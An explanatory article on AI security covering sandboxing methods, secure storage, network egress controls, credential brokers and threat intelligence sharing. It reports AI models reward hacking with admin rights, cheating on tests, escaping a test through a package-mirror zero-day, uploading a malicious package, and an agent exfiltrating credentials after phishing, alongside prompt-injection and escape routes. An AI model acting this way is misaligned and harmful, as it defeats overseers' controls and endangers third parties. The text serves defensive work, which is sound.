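# Sandbox testing, secure data storage and threat intelligence sharing in AI security

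## The assets, the attackers and the three practices

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems, and of the people and organisations they affect, against theft, tampering and accidental harm. Most of its methods come from ordinary computer security, and three of them provide much of the protection. Sandbox testing means running a model, or code that a model has written, inside an enforced boundary. Secure storage keeps models and data secret and unaltered. Threat intelligence sharing means telling other organisations what one has learned from an attack, so that they can prepare for similar ones they may face.

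A model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers it acquires in training. Much of the present concern is about agents, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as hybrids of an AI model and ordinary software. The model reads a request and plans the work, a memory stores what happened earlier, and tools let the model search, read files, send email or run commands. An agent that reads web pages, remembers them and runs commands gives an attacker many more routes than a plain chatbot, which has only the one from what the user types to what the model answers. An agent's mistakes can also delete a file or spend money.

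### What there is to protect

Security engineers call anything worth protecting an asset, and they classify harm to it by the property lost. *Web Application Security Fundamentals* (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003), a Microsoft guide that is old but still clear on the basics, distinguishes confidentiality (nobody reads the data without permission), integrity (nobody alters it, by accident or on purpose) and availability (the system keeps working for its legitimate users). An asset can lose all three, though usually one matters most.

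A developer's **weights** need to be kept confidential. The American research organisation RAND (2024) explains that they condense everything expensive about a model, namely the data, research and computing time. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief gets the model without paying those costs. Running it requires its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and some computing power, which RAND put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The developer's monitoring and usage limits no longer apply, because they run on the developer's own servers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen training technique helps only someone with the computers, data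 and engineers to apply it, whereas a weights file can be used at once.

**Training data** is harder to keep secret, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Someone who tampers with it by planting examples can change how the finished model behaves, an attack known as data poisoning. **Reference documents**, the files a system looks up while it answers, need protection from both theft and tampering. A company's contracts or medical records are confidential, and an altered document can change the system's answers the same day, without retraining.

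**User logs** hold what people have typed into a system, which may include things they would tell few others. Kim and colleagues cite real incidents in which flaws in agents exposed users' chat histories and personal information. **Credentials**, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to a computer system, are often stored nearby. An agent that can read a user's email must hold some credential for the mailbox, and anyone who copies that credential can usually read the email too.

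**Test results** are easier to overlook. OpenAI measures what a model can do before release in order to choose its safeguards, so that choice becomes unreliable if the model obtains the answers instead of solving the problems. Some assets belong to **outside parties**. During a misconfigured test at the AI developer Anthropic, a model uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems installed it.

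### Where the harm comes from

*Outsiders* are the attackers most people picture, and they vary enormously. RAND sorts them by the resources behind a single operation:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
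| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the strongest states rank highest |

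The table matters because calling a system "secure" means little without naming the attacker. A measure that stops every amateur may not even slow an intelligence agency. RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups that range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of a device. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about what states can do. RAND suspects its estimates are too low because the public never hears of most state operations.

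*Insiders* are in the third row because RAND judges that defending against a disgruntled researcher takes an investment comparable to defending against a criminal syndicate. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill but starts with access that the syndicate would have to work to gain. Concern about insiders was one of the few points on which RAND's experts agreed. Insiders need not mean harm, and Meier and colleagues include the casual user who stumbles across sensitive data.

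*Malicious files and data* reach a system when someone inside, or an agent, brings them in, so the attacker needs no direct contact with the target. Kim and colleagues describe web pages and documents with hidden instructions, which a model may follow because it receives them as text alongside the user's request. They also describe an attack that works only on AI, in which attackers register plausible software package names that models sometimes invent and fill the packages with malicious code. People are not much harder to fool. A fake OpenAI repository climbed the trending list on Hugging Face, a site where developers exchange models and data, before anyone found the malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a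 document that an agent picks up in a routine search and that corrupts the agent's long-term memory, changing its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated task.

*A capable model acting beyond its task* can be a threat without any attacker. Developers train models by rewarding completed tasks, and a model can learn to earn the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular update time, though the site's interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the record, which earned it the reward. Such behaviour is common. Gold (2026) reports in *What went wrong* that every leading model in a recent round of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to cheat at least some of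 the time. In 2026 several models under test went further and broke into other organisations' systems.

An attack can combine these sources. InfoQ (2026) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which testers sent an employee a phishing message (a fraudulent message made to look legitimate). It led the employee to give Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. An outsider wrote the message, an insider acted on it in good faith, and the model sent out the credentials as instructed. Asking the agent to judge whether a request is legitimate would have stopped very few of these attempts. Limits on which files it could read or which addresses it could contact would not have depended on its judgement.

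### What each practice does

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code or model inside it can read, change or contact, in order to contain the damage when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries around its programming agent, one for files and one for the network, and the company's documentation warns that either is weak without the other. A hijacked agent with no network limit can send out any secret it can read, and one with no file limit can alter the machine's settings until it gains network access. Sandboxes matter most in testing, because developers often switch off a model's safeguards to see its full abilities, and the sandbox then has to contain the model without them.

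Secure storage protects the asset itself. Encryption scrambles a stored file so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends encrypting model weights in databases, file systems and backups. Encryption does nothing against a person who legitimately holds the key, so the brief also recommends that critical operations require two or more administrators to act together, and that the firm log what its staff do. Every extra copy of a file adds risk, since a thief will go for the least protected one. Storage also has to guard against tampering, which may leave the file in place and looking normal.

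Sharing threat intelligence helps organisations other than the first victim by shortening the time in which the same attack keeps working on them. The first organisation works out what happened and publishes or passes on something that others can look for, such as an address the attacker used or a description of the method. The others then search their own records and close the same gap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and, as Willison (2026) noted, found three similar incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had held those records for months without finding the incidents. The benefit depends on recipients searching their records, and warnings tend to reach careful organisations first.

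### One request at three levels

Meier and colleagues divide a system's defences into three levels. The network level is the equipment that carries and filters traffic between machines. The host level is the machine, physical or virtual, with its operating system, accounts and files. The application level is the program that does the work a user asked for. Their guide concerns websites, but the division fits AI agents equally well. Suppose a user asks a programming agent to install a charting package, which is ready-made code written by someone else, and then to read a file of sales figures.

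The request arrives at the application level, where the agent's program first establishes who the user is (authentication) and what that user may do (authorisation). The model then turns the request into an installation command and a file read, and the program can check whether the package is on the approved list and whether the file is inside the project folder. These are the only checks that deal with what the user meant, and they are also the easiest to fool. If the model has invented the package's name and an attacker has registered it, nothing about the request looks wrong, because the user did ask for a package.

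Both actions then pass to the host. Programs normally reach the disk and the network by sending requests to the **kernel**, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the rights of the account each program runs under, then carries out the request or refuses it. Installing a package can run its author's code with all the agent's rights. If the agent's account can open every file the user owns, a malicious package can open the user's saved credentials. The rule of **least privilege** guards against this by giving each person, program or model only the access its task needs, which here is access to the project folder.

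The host can enforce a stronger separation by running the agent in a container or a virtual machine. A **container** is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes. The malicious package would have access only to a small private file system that would not contain the user's credentials. But a container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let code inside the container reach the whole machine. A **virtual machine** is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Hardware features and a small control program separate it from the host, so code that takes over the inner kernel must still get through that separation. Virtual machines use more memory than containers and start more slowly.

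Protection also depends on which parts of the agent run inside the boundary. Anthropic's programming agent can sandbox the individual commands it runs, which would cover the installation. The file read may instead go through one of the agent's built-in tools, which the command sandbox does not cover, according to the company's documentation. Two parts of the same request can therefore be subject to different limits on the same machine. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar wrapper.

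Downloading the package involves the network level, where a firewall allows or blocks connections according to rules. The cautious rule for outbound connections, those that start inside the sandbox and go out, is default deny, which blocks everything not expressly allowed. That would also block the installation, so the operator usually makes an exception. OpenAI's test containers fetched packages from an internal service that kept copies of public ones, so the containers had no direct contact with the internet. If the chart package turned out to be malicious, default deny would stop it from sending the sales figures to its author.

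That arrangement worked until models under test found a **zero-day** in the package service, a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. The name means that the maker has had zero days to fix it. The remedy for a known flaw is to install the maker's patch promptly, but a zero-day has no patch, so any protection has to come from another control that the flaw does not affect. OpenAI (2026) reported the flaw to the maker, which was the necessary first step towards a patch for everyone else who ran the software.

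Meier and colleagues include a warning from a Microsoft security specialist that a weakness at any one of the levels exposes the other two. This happened with the package service, where a flaw in one application undid a network rule. Chu divides agents more finely, into seven layers, and makes the stronger claim that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. A control can still contain an attack that it cannot detect. The host limit in the example would keep the malicious package away from the user's credentials even if nobody had noticed that the package was malicious.

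## Isolating a model's code from the machine it runs on

Suppose the malicious charting package has reached the host and tries to open the file that holds the user's saved credentials. It has to make a **system call**, a request in a fixed format that passes control to the kernel, which does the work and returns a result. Linux has several hundred system calls, for tasks such as opening files, starting other programs and connecting to the network. Without isolation, the kernel returns the credential file's contents, because the package runs with the user's permissions.

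Engineers have four common ways to change that outcome, and they differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the package can still reach. The kernel is a very large program with full control of the machine, so a flaw in any part the package can reach may give the package that control too.

### A process with restrictions

The lightest method runs the package as an ordinary process on the host and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. Linux has two mechanisms for this that need no administrator rights. Landlock restricts a process to a list of folders it may read or write. Seccomp filters system calls by type, so it can block those a process doesn't need, such as calls for tracing other programs or mounting disks. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that combines the two to confine the commands an AI agent runs.

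Sandlock creates a new process, applies the Landlock rules and installs the seccomp filter before the untrusted code starts. The process cannot remove the rules, and any program it launches inherits them. When the package tries to open the credentials, the filter allows the call because almost every program has to open files. Landlock then checks the file's location against its list and finds no entry that covers it, so the kernel returns an error.

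Leaving file names to Landlock avoids a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program that opens a file gives the kernel only the memory address of the file's name. If a checker outside the kernel read the name at that address and approved it, another part of the program could change the name before the kernel read it. Landlock avoids this because it runs its check inside the kernel, on the file that the kernel is actually opening.

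Some decisions depend on details known only when the program runs, such as the address a connection will go to. Sandlock passes these decisions to a supervisor, a small trusted program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the request once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the call itself. If it cannot decide safely, it refuses the request.

All of this relies on the host's kernel, which the package still calls directly. To break out, an attacker needs a flaw in the supervisor or a kernel flaw that the permitted calls can reach. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from what Sandlock defends against. They ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the allowed folders, and all gave the intended result. The checks confirm that the rules work as written, but none of them was an attempt to break out.

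The easiest mistake is to allow access to too many folders. Build tools need their temporary folders, and a user tired of error messages may allow the whole home folder, which exposes the credentials again. Rules that match program names are also weak because code can rename or rewrite a program, so Sandlock uses such matches only as a signal to tighten other limits. The kernel version matters too. Landlock gained its features gradually, so a tool on an old kernel may enforce less than its settings specify. Sandlock will not start on any Linux kernel older than version 6.12.

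### A container

A container's request to open the credentials still goes straight to the host's kernel, but the kernel looks for the file in the container's own file tree, doesn't find it, and returns a "no such file" error. Docker, the best-known container system, also applies a seccomp filter by default. A kernel feature called cgroups can cap the memory and processor time that a container uses. Sandlock's supervisor counts requests for memory instead, and Wang and Zheng concede that cgroups are more robust against code that tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

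To escape a container, an attacker needs a flaw in the shared kernel or in the software that sets up the containers. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, notes that a kernel flaw exposes every container on the host.

A careless operator can expose the host even when the software has no flaws. Attaching a host folder to the container gives a coding agent the project files it needs, but it becomes dangerous when the folder is the user's whole home directory. Docker's privileged mode removes most of the restrictions and gives the container access to the host's devices. Some operators also give a container access to the container service's control channel, so that an agent can build and start other containers. Anyone with access to that channel can start a container with any rights, including access to the host's entire disk. These settings work as designed, so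 no patch will help, and the operator has to remove them.

### A container behind a user-space kernel

gVisor, a system from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. It is a user-space kernel, meaning that it runs as an ordinary program without the privileges of the host's kernel. It has two main parts. Sentry intercepts the system calls that come from the container and does most of what a kernel would do with them. Gofer is a separate process that deals with files on the host.

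When the package tries to open the credentials, Sentry receives the call, looks for the file in the container's tree and returns an error if it is not there. If the package asks for a file it may read, such as the sales figures, Gofer fetches it. The host's kernel gets its requests from gVisor's own processes, which need far fewer kinds of system call than ordinary programs.

An attacker therefore has to take over Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that Sentry's few permitted calls can reach. This is harder than breaking out of a plain container. However, *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks gVisor's isolation below that of Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine, because the host still handles some of gVisor's system calls.

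*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, uses gVisor to contain agents tricked into running malicious commands. It claims that such an agent cannot reach the host or the files of other containers. This is true only if gVisor has no exploitable flaw and the operator has attached nothing sensitive to the container. The design runs on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, where the operator must select gVisor for the workloads that need it. Without this setting, a workload runs in a plain container, and the mistake is easy to overlook because the agent works just as well.

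### A lightweight virtual machine

In a virtual machine, the package makes its system call to the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel. Firecracker, a control program from Amazon, starts virtual machines that simulate very little of a normal computer's hardware. The guest kernel looks for the credentials on a virtual disk, which is one large file on the host. When it needs data from that disk, it asks a simulated disk device for blocks by number, and Firecracker reads those blocks from the file. The user's credentials are not on the virtual disk, and the host's kernel never gets a request to open them.

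*SideKernel* (2026), a paper about running coding agents in small virtual machines on Apple computers, is nearly right to argue that this puts the host's kernel out of the agent's reach. Code in the virtual machine cannot call the host's kernel, but it can send requests to simulated devices, and the control program that simulates them runs on the host. The hardware separation also relies on some code in the host's operating system. To reach the host, an attacker has to take over the guest kernel, or already be an administrator inside the virtual machine, and then find a flaw in the control program, the supporting operating system code or the processor.

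So the number of simulated devices matters a lot. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker because it simulates few of them, and because its private link between the virtual machine and the host carries only the channels the host offers. Operators can also restrict the control program's process, so that an attacker who takes it over is still confined.

Most mistakes that defeat a virtual machine's isolation involve what the operator lets into it. A shared folder with write access lets code in the machine change files outside it. A long-lived credential is as easy to steal from the virtual disk as from anywhere else. Reusing a virtual machine lets one job leave something behind for the next, which is a reason to start a new machine for every job, as *Tracekit Box* does.

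### What the separation costs

The table lists rough start-up times from Wang and Zheng and, for each kind of isolation, one runtime overhead figure from work published in 2025 or 2026.

| Isolation | Start-up | Running cost | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | 6 ms | No measurable loss of throughput | Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory |
| Container (Docker) | 300 ms | About 24% lower throughput | The same Redis test |
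| User-space kernel (gVisor) | 200 ms | 20–40% on sequential file reads, plus 2–5 ms for each new network connection | Healthcare agents that call a model over the network |
| Lightweight virtual machine (Firecracker) | 100 ms | Noticeably slower memory copying | General speed tests of processor and memory |

The overheads were measured on different machines doing different work, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the four. The Redis comparison is fair, since both systems ran the same test on one small computer, but it comes from the makers of Sandlock, the faster system. On the same computer, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start a program that prints one line. Sandlock's makers also report that when it has to check each message against a list of permitted hosts, a short exchange between two programs takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker adds no delay.

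A virtual machine can appear to start faster than a container partly because published startup times stop measuring at different points. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which compares several systems with Edera, another system based on virtual machines, measured the time until a container was running inside the virtual machine. Its startup time for Firecracker was longer than an earlier published figure, which covered only the virtual machine's boot. Edera's own virtual machines take about a second to start, and the paper's solution is to start them before they are needed.

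Start-up delay matters more when sandboxes start often. Wang and Zheng note that a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. If each of thirty commands takes 300 milliseconds to start, they add nine seconds of waiting per minute, compared with less than a fifth of a second at Sandlock's speed. An operator can avoid most of that delay by keeping one container or virtual machine open for the whole session, but then one command's leftovers can affect the next.

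The delay matters little in the healthcare case. The agents wait between half a second and three seconds for each answer from the model, so a few extra milliseconds per connection add at most about 1%. The slower file reads would matter more to a build that reads thousands of source files, and some build tools also depend on fine details of Linux's system calls that gVisor does not reproduce perfectly.

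Restricted processes and containers use the host's kernel, so they need little extra memory. gVisor uses more memory because it runs a second kernel for each sandbox. A virtual machine needs memory for a whole guest kernel, and the operator has to decide in advance how much to allot, so a computer that can run hundreds of containers may run far fewer virtual machines if each gets a lot of memory.

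### Why graphics processors complicate isolation

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which do not fit neatly into any of the four arrangements. A GPU is almost a separate computer, with its own memory and internal software. Programs control it through a driver, a large piece of code from the manufacturer that runs mostly inside the host's kernel.

When a package uses the GPU, it opens a special file that represents the device and sends commands through it in a format that only the driver understands. A seccomp filter can allow or block this kind of call, but it cannot inspect the details of a command because it cannot read the program's memory, where they are stored. A container with GPU access can therefore send input directly to a large amount of privileged code. gVisor can check which commands it forwards, but the host's driver still has to carry them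 out.

An operator can assign a physical GPU to a virtual machine and run the driver inside it. An attacker in the virtual machine then can't reach the host's driver but can reach the GPU itself. For speed, a GPU reads and writes the computer's memory directly, without going through the kernel each time, so the host has to set up another piece of hardware to confine the GPU to its own virtual machine's memory. The operator also has to clear the GPU's memory and reset it between jobs, or data could pass from one user to another. This setup dedicates an expensive chip to a single virtual machine. Firecracker's isolation is strong partly because it offers few devices, and a GPU would be among the most complicated to add.

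The usual solution is to keep the GPU away from the untrusted code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this in its open-source testing framework, Inspect. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explained in August 2025 that the model and Inspect run outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends in the commands the model asks for. The sandbox then needs no GPU, and its code can run on a different machine from the one that holds the model's weights. The healthcare agents are similarly separated from their model, which Amazon hosts. This separation doesn't work when the task needs a GPU, as when a tester asks an agent to train a small model. A sensible operator would then run the job on a dedicated machine.

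### Choosing for three workloads

*Running a user's script* is the easiest case. A chatbot that analyses a spreadsheet often writes a short program and runs it on the provider's servers, next to the programs of many strangers. A hostile user who breaks out can get at everybody else's data. Wang and Zheng, who make a much lighter tool, say that a small virtual machine is still the right choice here, and providers largely agree. According to *SideKernel*, Firecracker runs customers' code in Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services, and small virtual machines also underlie E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial sandbox services for AI agents. Small virtual machines suit this case because each script is short and needs few files, and the provider can start some machines in advance. gVisor is a reasonable second choice where virtual machines are unavailable.

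*A coding agent on a laptop* serves one user, runs many short commands, and has to change real project files that sit beside the user's credentials. The user often lacks administrator rights. A restricted process suits these conditions well, and Anthropic's tool for confining local agents uses the operating system's own sandboxing to do this.

The kernel should enforce the limits, rather than the agent. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four OpenClaw-type assistants, which are open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and can install extensions. In all four, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could get past the check. The study excluded coding agents because they have tighter controls, but the same problem can arise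 in any local agent. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. Written security instructions to the model were also unreliable, since later text could override them. Pirch and colleagues conclude that well-known operating-system techniques would fix many of the weaknesses, though some of what these agents can do is insecure by design.

Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different rights. One command may read private data but have no network access, and pass its result to another that has network access but cannot open the data. A hijacked stage then has only the rights the task's author gave it. It can still pass on misleading text, and the author has to divide the task sensibly. Sandlock can hold back an agent's file changes for the user to review, then accept or discard.

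Whether a laptop needs a virtual machine depends on which threats the user wants to guard against. File restrictions can stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder or a package from reading saved passwords. They don't stop code that carries a working kernel exploit, but a virtual machine puts a separate kernel between that code and the laptop's own. *SideKernel* uses a virtual machine but leaves open how its security compares with that of macOS's built-in process restrictions. Both approaches leave another risk, because the agent's work has to return to the project folder and the user will later run it on the laptop, often without a sandbox. *Tracekit Box* addresses this by requiring a decision on every file that leaves the sandbox, and its makers know of no competing tool that does so by default.

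A test of a model's hacking ability needs the strongest boundary, because the model's task is to attack systems. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, covers tests in which the tester has weakened or removed the model's safeguards, and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's restraint. AISI's toolkit offers containers for simpler set-ups and full virtual machines for high-risk tests. It rates isolation separately for the tools a model may use, the host and the network, which needs its own limits. In 2025 AISI was mainly worried that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, although it was already running tests that asked agents to escape. It also identified a weakness in its own design. Inspect sends commands into the sandbox and reads the results, so an agent could try to use those results to attack Inspect.

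A sandbox can reveal information about its surroundings even if the agent inside cannot escape. In April 2026, AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent sandboxed on its research platform had worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. Such knowledge gives an agent a better idea of where to look for a way out.

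### The December 2026 test-network result

Attacks on all of these boundaries are now likely to get stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation only in April, and that network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

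The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network keeps its corporate, management and research systems apart, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs protective software on its machines. The models started on a separate machine with a network connection and no login details. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

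Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut one more short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs are within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its weakest class of attacker.

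The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching or responding, and the machines lacked the latest patches. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that uses virtualisation to protect stored login secrets, because it worked badly on virtual machines. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A router configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, when they should first have had to break into the outward-facing machines. The same kind of error can break a container's isolation.

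The models' target was the simulated company, not the hosts beneath it, and the tests ran without internet access, so none of this was a sandbox escape. The result is still relevant to sandboxes because finding a way through a kernel or hypervisor takes much the same skills as the models used here. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments, built and repaired their own tools, and combined what they learned in different places, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

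*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September report by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It averaged 100% on separate exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its ability to avoid detection barely changed, at 52% compared with 51% for Sol. A well-maintained virtual machine should count as a hardened target, so the result is somewhat reassuring, but Zero Energy was a hardened network and was compromised within three months.

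Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he expects downloadable models to have comparable abilities during 2027, Help Net Security reports, and he advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Decisions to rely on containers are often that old. He also wants organisations to patch flaws within hours rather than days. For a sandbox, that includes flaws in the host's kernel, the container software and the hypervisor that runs the virtual machine.

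## Limiting what a sandboxed model can reach

File limits and separate kernels protect the machine an agent runs on, but they don't restrict its connections to other machines. Most useful work needs some of those connections. The agent may have to download the charting package, for example, or read the sales figures from a database server. Operators usually apply a default-deny policy, which blocks every connection except those the task needs, and most failures come from the exceptions they allow.

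### Starting from nothing

Blocking only a list of forbidden destinations works badly because an attacker can register a new address in minutes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, blocks connections to and from the agent by default. It then lets the agent reach the service that turns domain names into numeric addresses, a gateway to its tools, and a short list of outside domains, typically just the model provider's. The sandboxes that run the agent's code usually get no outside access.

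Network restrictions must be enforced where the agent's code cannot change them. On Linux, Anthropic's programming agent runs sandboxed commands in a separate network space whose only way out is a proxy, an intermediary program that runs outside the sandbox. Tools that don't support the proxy fail to connect. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a firewall rule tied to the agent's user account, which also applies to traffic from any program the agent starts.

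A sandbox may fail to enforce a rule in its settings file. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a bug in Anthropic's sandbox software that let code inside the sandbox make outside requests when the user had listed no allowed domains, the strictest policy a user can write. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug. Users can catch such a failure by trying a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox, and Anthropic's documentation now lists commands for this. According to the documentation, the user must ask the agent to run them, because a command the user types usually runs outside the sandbox and so doesn't test it.

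### Four ways to open it

The simplest exception is a list of allowed destinations. *Caging the Agents* gives each kind of healthcare agent its own list. Research agents can reach the model provider, GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents can reach the model provider and two messaging services. Ordinary firewall rules match numeric addresses, which large services change often, so the list needs regular updates or a firewall that matches domain names. Either way, the filter has little information for telling legitimate traffic from harmful traffic. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.

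A filtering proxy receives each request, compares it with the rules, and makes the outside connection itself if the rules allow it. Anthropic's proxy by default does not decrypt traffic and checks only the hostname. To check the rest of an encrypted request, a proxy has to decrypt it. The operator installs a certificate that makes programs in the sandbox trust the proxy, which then reads each request and encrypts it again for the real destination.

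*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models through trial and reward, describes a proxy of this kind. Its rules match the host, the path (which page or file) and the method (the part of a web request that distinguishes a download from an upload). The proxy denies any request that matches no rule. It refuses immediately and gives the reason, so that tools don't hang. A trial mode logs what a policy would block without blocking it. Because the proxy holds everyone's traffic in readable form, it is a good target for attackers.

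An allowed domain name can still lead to a destination that should be blocked. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents, whose proxy refuses an allowed name if it leads to an internal address. Docker warns of domain fronting, in which a request appears to be for a permitted site but is really for another site behind the same hosting provider. A proxy can't detect this without decrypting the traffic.

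An internal package mirror, like the package service in OpenAI's tests, removes the public registry from the list. The network layer in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can redirect package requests to a mirror or to a fixed snapshot of a registry, and it logs which sandbox made each request. A snapshot improves security because it excludes malicious packages published after it was taken. It can also prevent cheating. *Avalon-M1* notes that the public Go package service would supply any later version of the project a model was working on, which could already contain the fix.

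A web cache does the same job for web pages. A strict cache serves only the pages it already holds, while a looser one fetches missing pages live from the internet. A live fetch sends the requested address to an outside server, and an address can contain text, so a program that can request any page can also send messages. OpenAI now requires case-by-case approval before its research workloads may use live fetching, and bars high-risk ones from any direct or indirect internet access.

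### The permitted service becomes part of the boundary

A sandbox with no direct internet access may still be allowed one connection, to a package mirror that uses the internet to collect new packages. The sandbox's isolation then depends on the mirror doing nothing for it except handing over packages, although the sandbox looks sealed on a network diagram. If code in the sandbox can get the mirror to fetch an address the code chooses, through either a flaw or an ordinary feature, the sandbox has internet access. The firewall's log will show only permitted traffic to the mirror.

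This is an indirect path, a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service, and it is how OpenAI's models got out of their test in July 2026. Even when the mirror works correctly, two sandboxes that cannot contact each other can use it to exchange files if it accepts uploads. Houlamy and colleagues observe that rules about destinations prevent neither problem, because all the traffic goes to an allowed destination. The service that looks up names can also leak information, since a lookup for an unfamiliar name may travel to a server run by the name's owner.

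An operator therefore has to check what every permitted service can reach, what it stores and who else uses it, and then check the same for the services it can reach. One remedy is to split the mirror across two machines, the first of which has internet access, collects the packages and passes copies to the second. The second machine has no internet access, and the sandbox can only read from it. An attacker who takes over the second machine still cannot reach the internet. SplitBench similarly uses firewall rules to stop its proxy from reaching the host or the private network, even if an attacker controls the proxy.

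The model provider is easy to overlook on this list, but an agent has to contact it to use the model, and it may also offer file storage and web search. If test runs share a storage account, one run could leave files for another. Searches that run on the provider's machines don't pass through the operator's proxy, so the proxy's rules don't apply to them. By default, SplitBench forwards only requests for the model's own output and blocks the rest.

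### Keeping credentials outside

Databases and code repositories usually require a credential, and any code in the sandbox can read a credential that the operator puts there. The audit described in *Caging the Agents* found 12 keys in one shell start-up file. It also found a configuration file that every account on the machine could open.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agents that ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to use a malicious instruction to get the model to read its own settings, and could then start new, unrestricted sessions with the stolen tokens. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Giving each token fewer rights would also have helped, but Anthropic considered it too weak on its own because it relies on a guess about what a model cannot do with a limited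 token, and models keep improving.

The usual method is a credential broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox that attaches credentials to requests. In Docker's version, the agent holds only a placeholder, which is useless to anyone who steals it. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host checks whether it matches a service declared in the setup. If it does, the proxy inserts the real credential and forwards the request.

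Anthropic's programming agent has a similar feature that lets the user list the hosts that should receive the real credential. Without that list, the proxy supplies it to every allowed host. If the user forgets to turn on decryption, the placeholder goes out unchanged and the login fails, which is safe. But the user can also hide only part of a file by giving a pattern that matches the secret, and if the pattern matches nothing, the real file stays readable by default.

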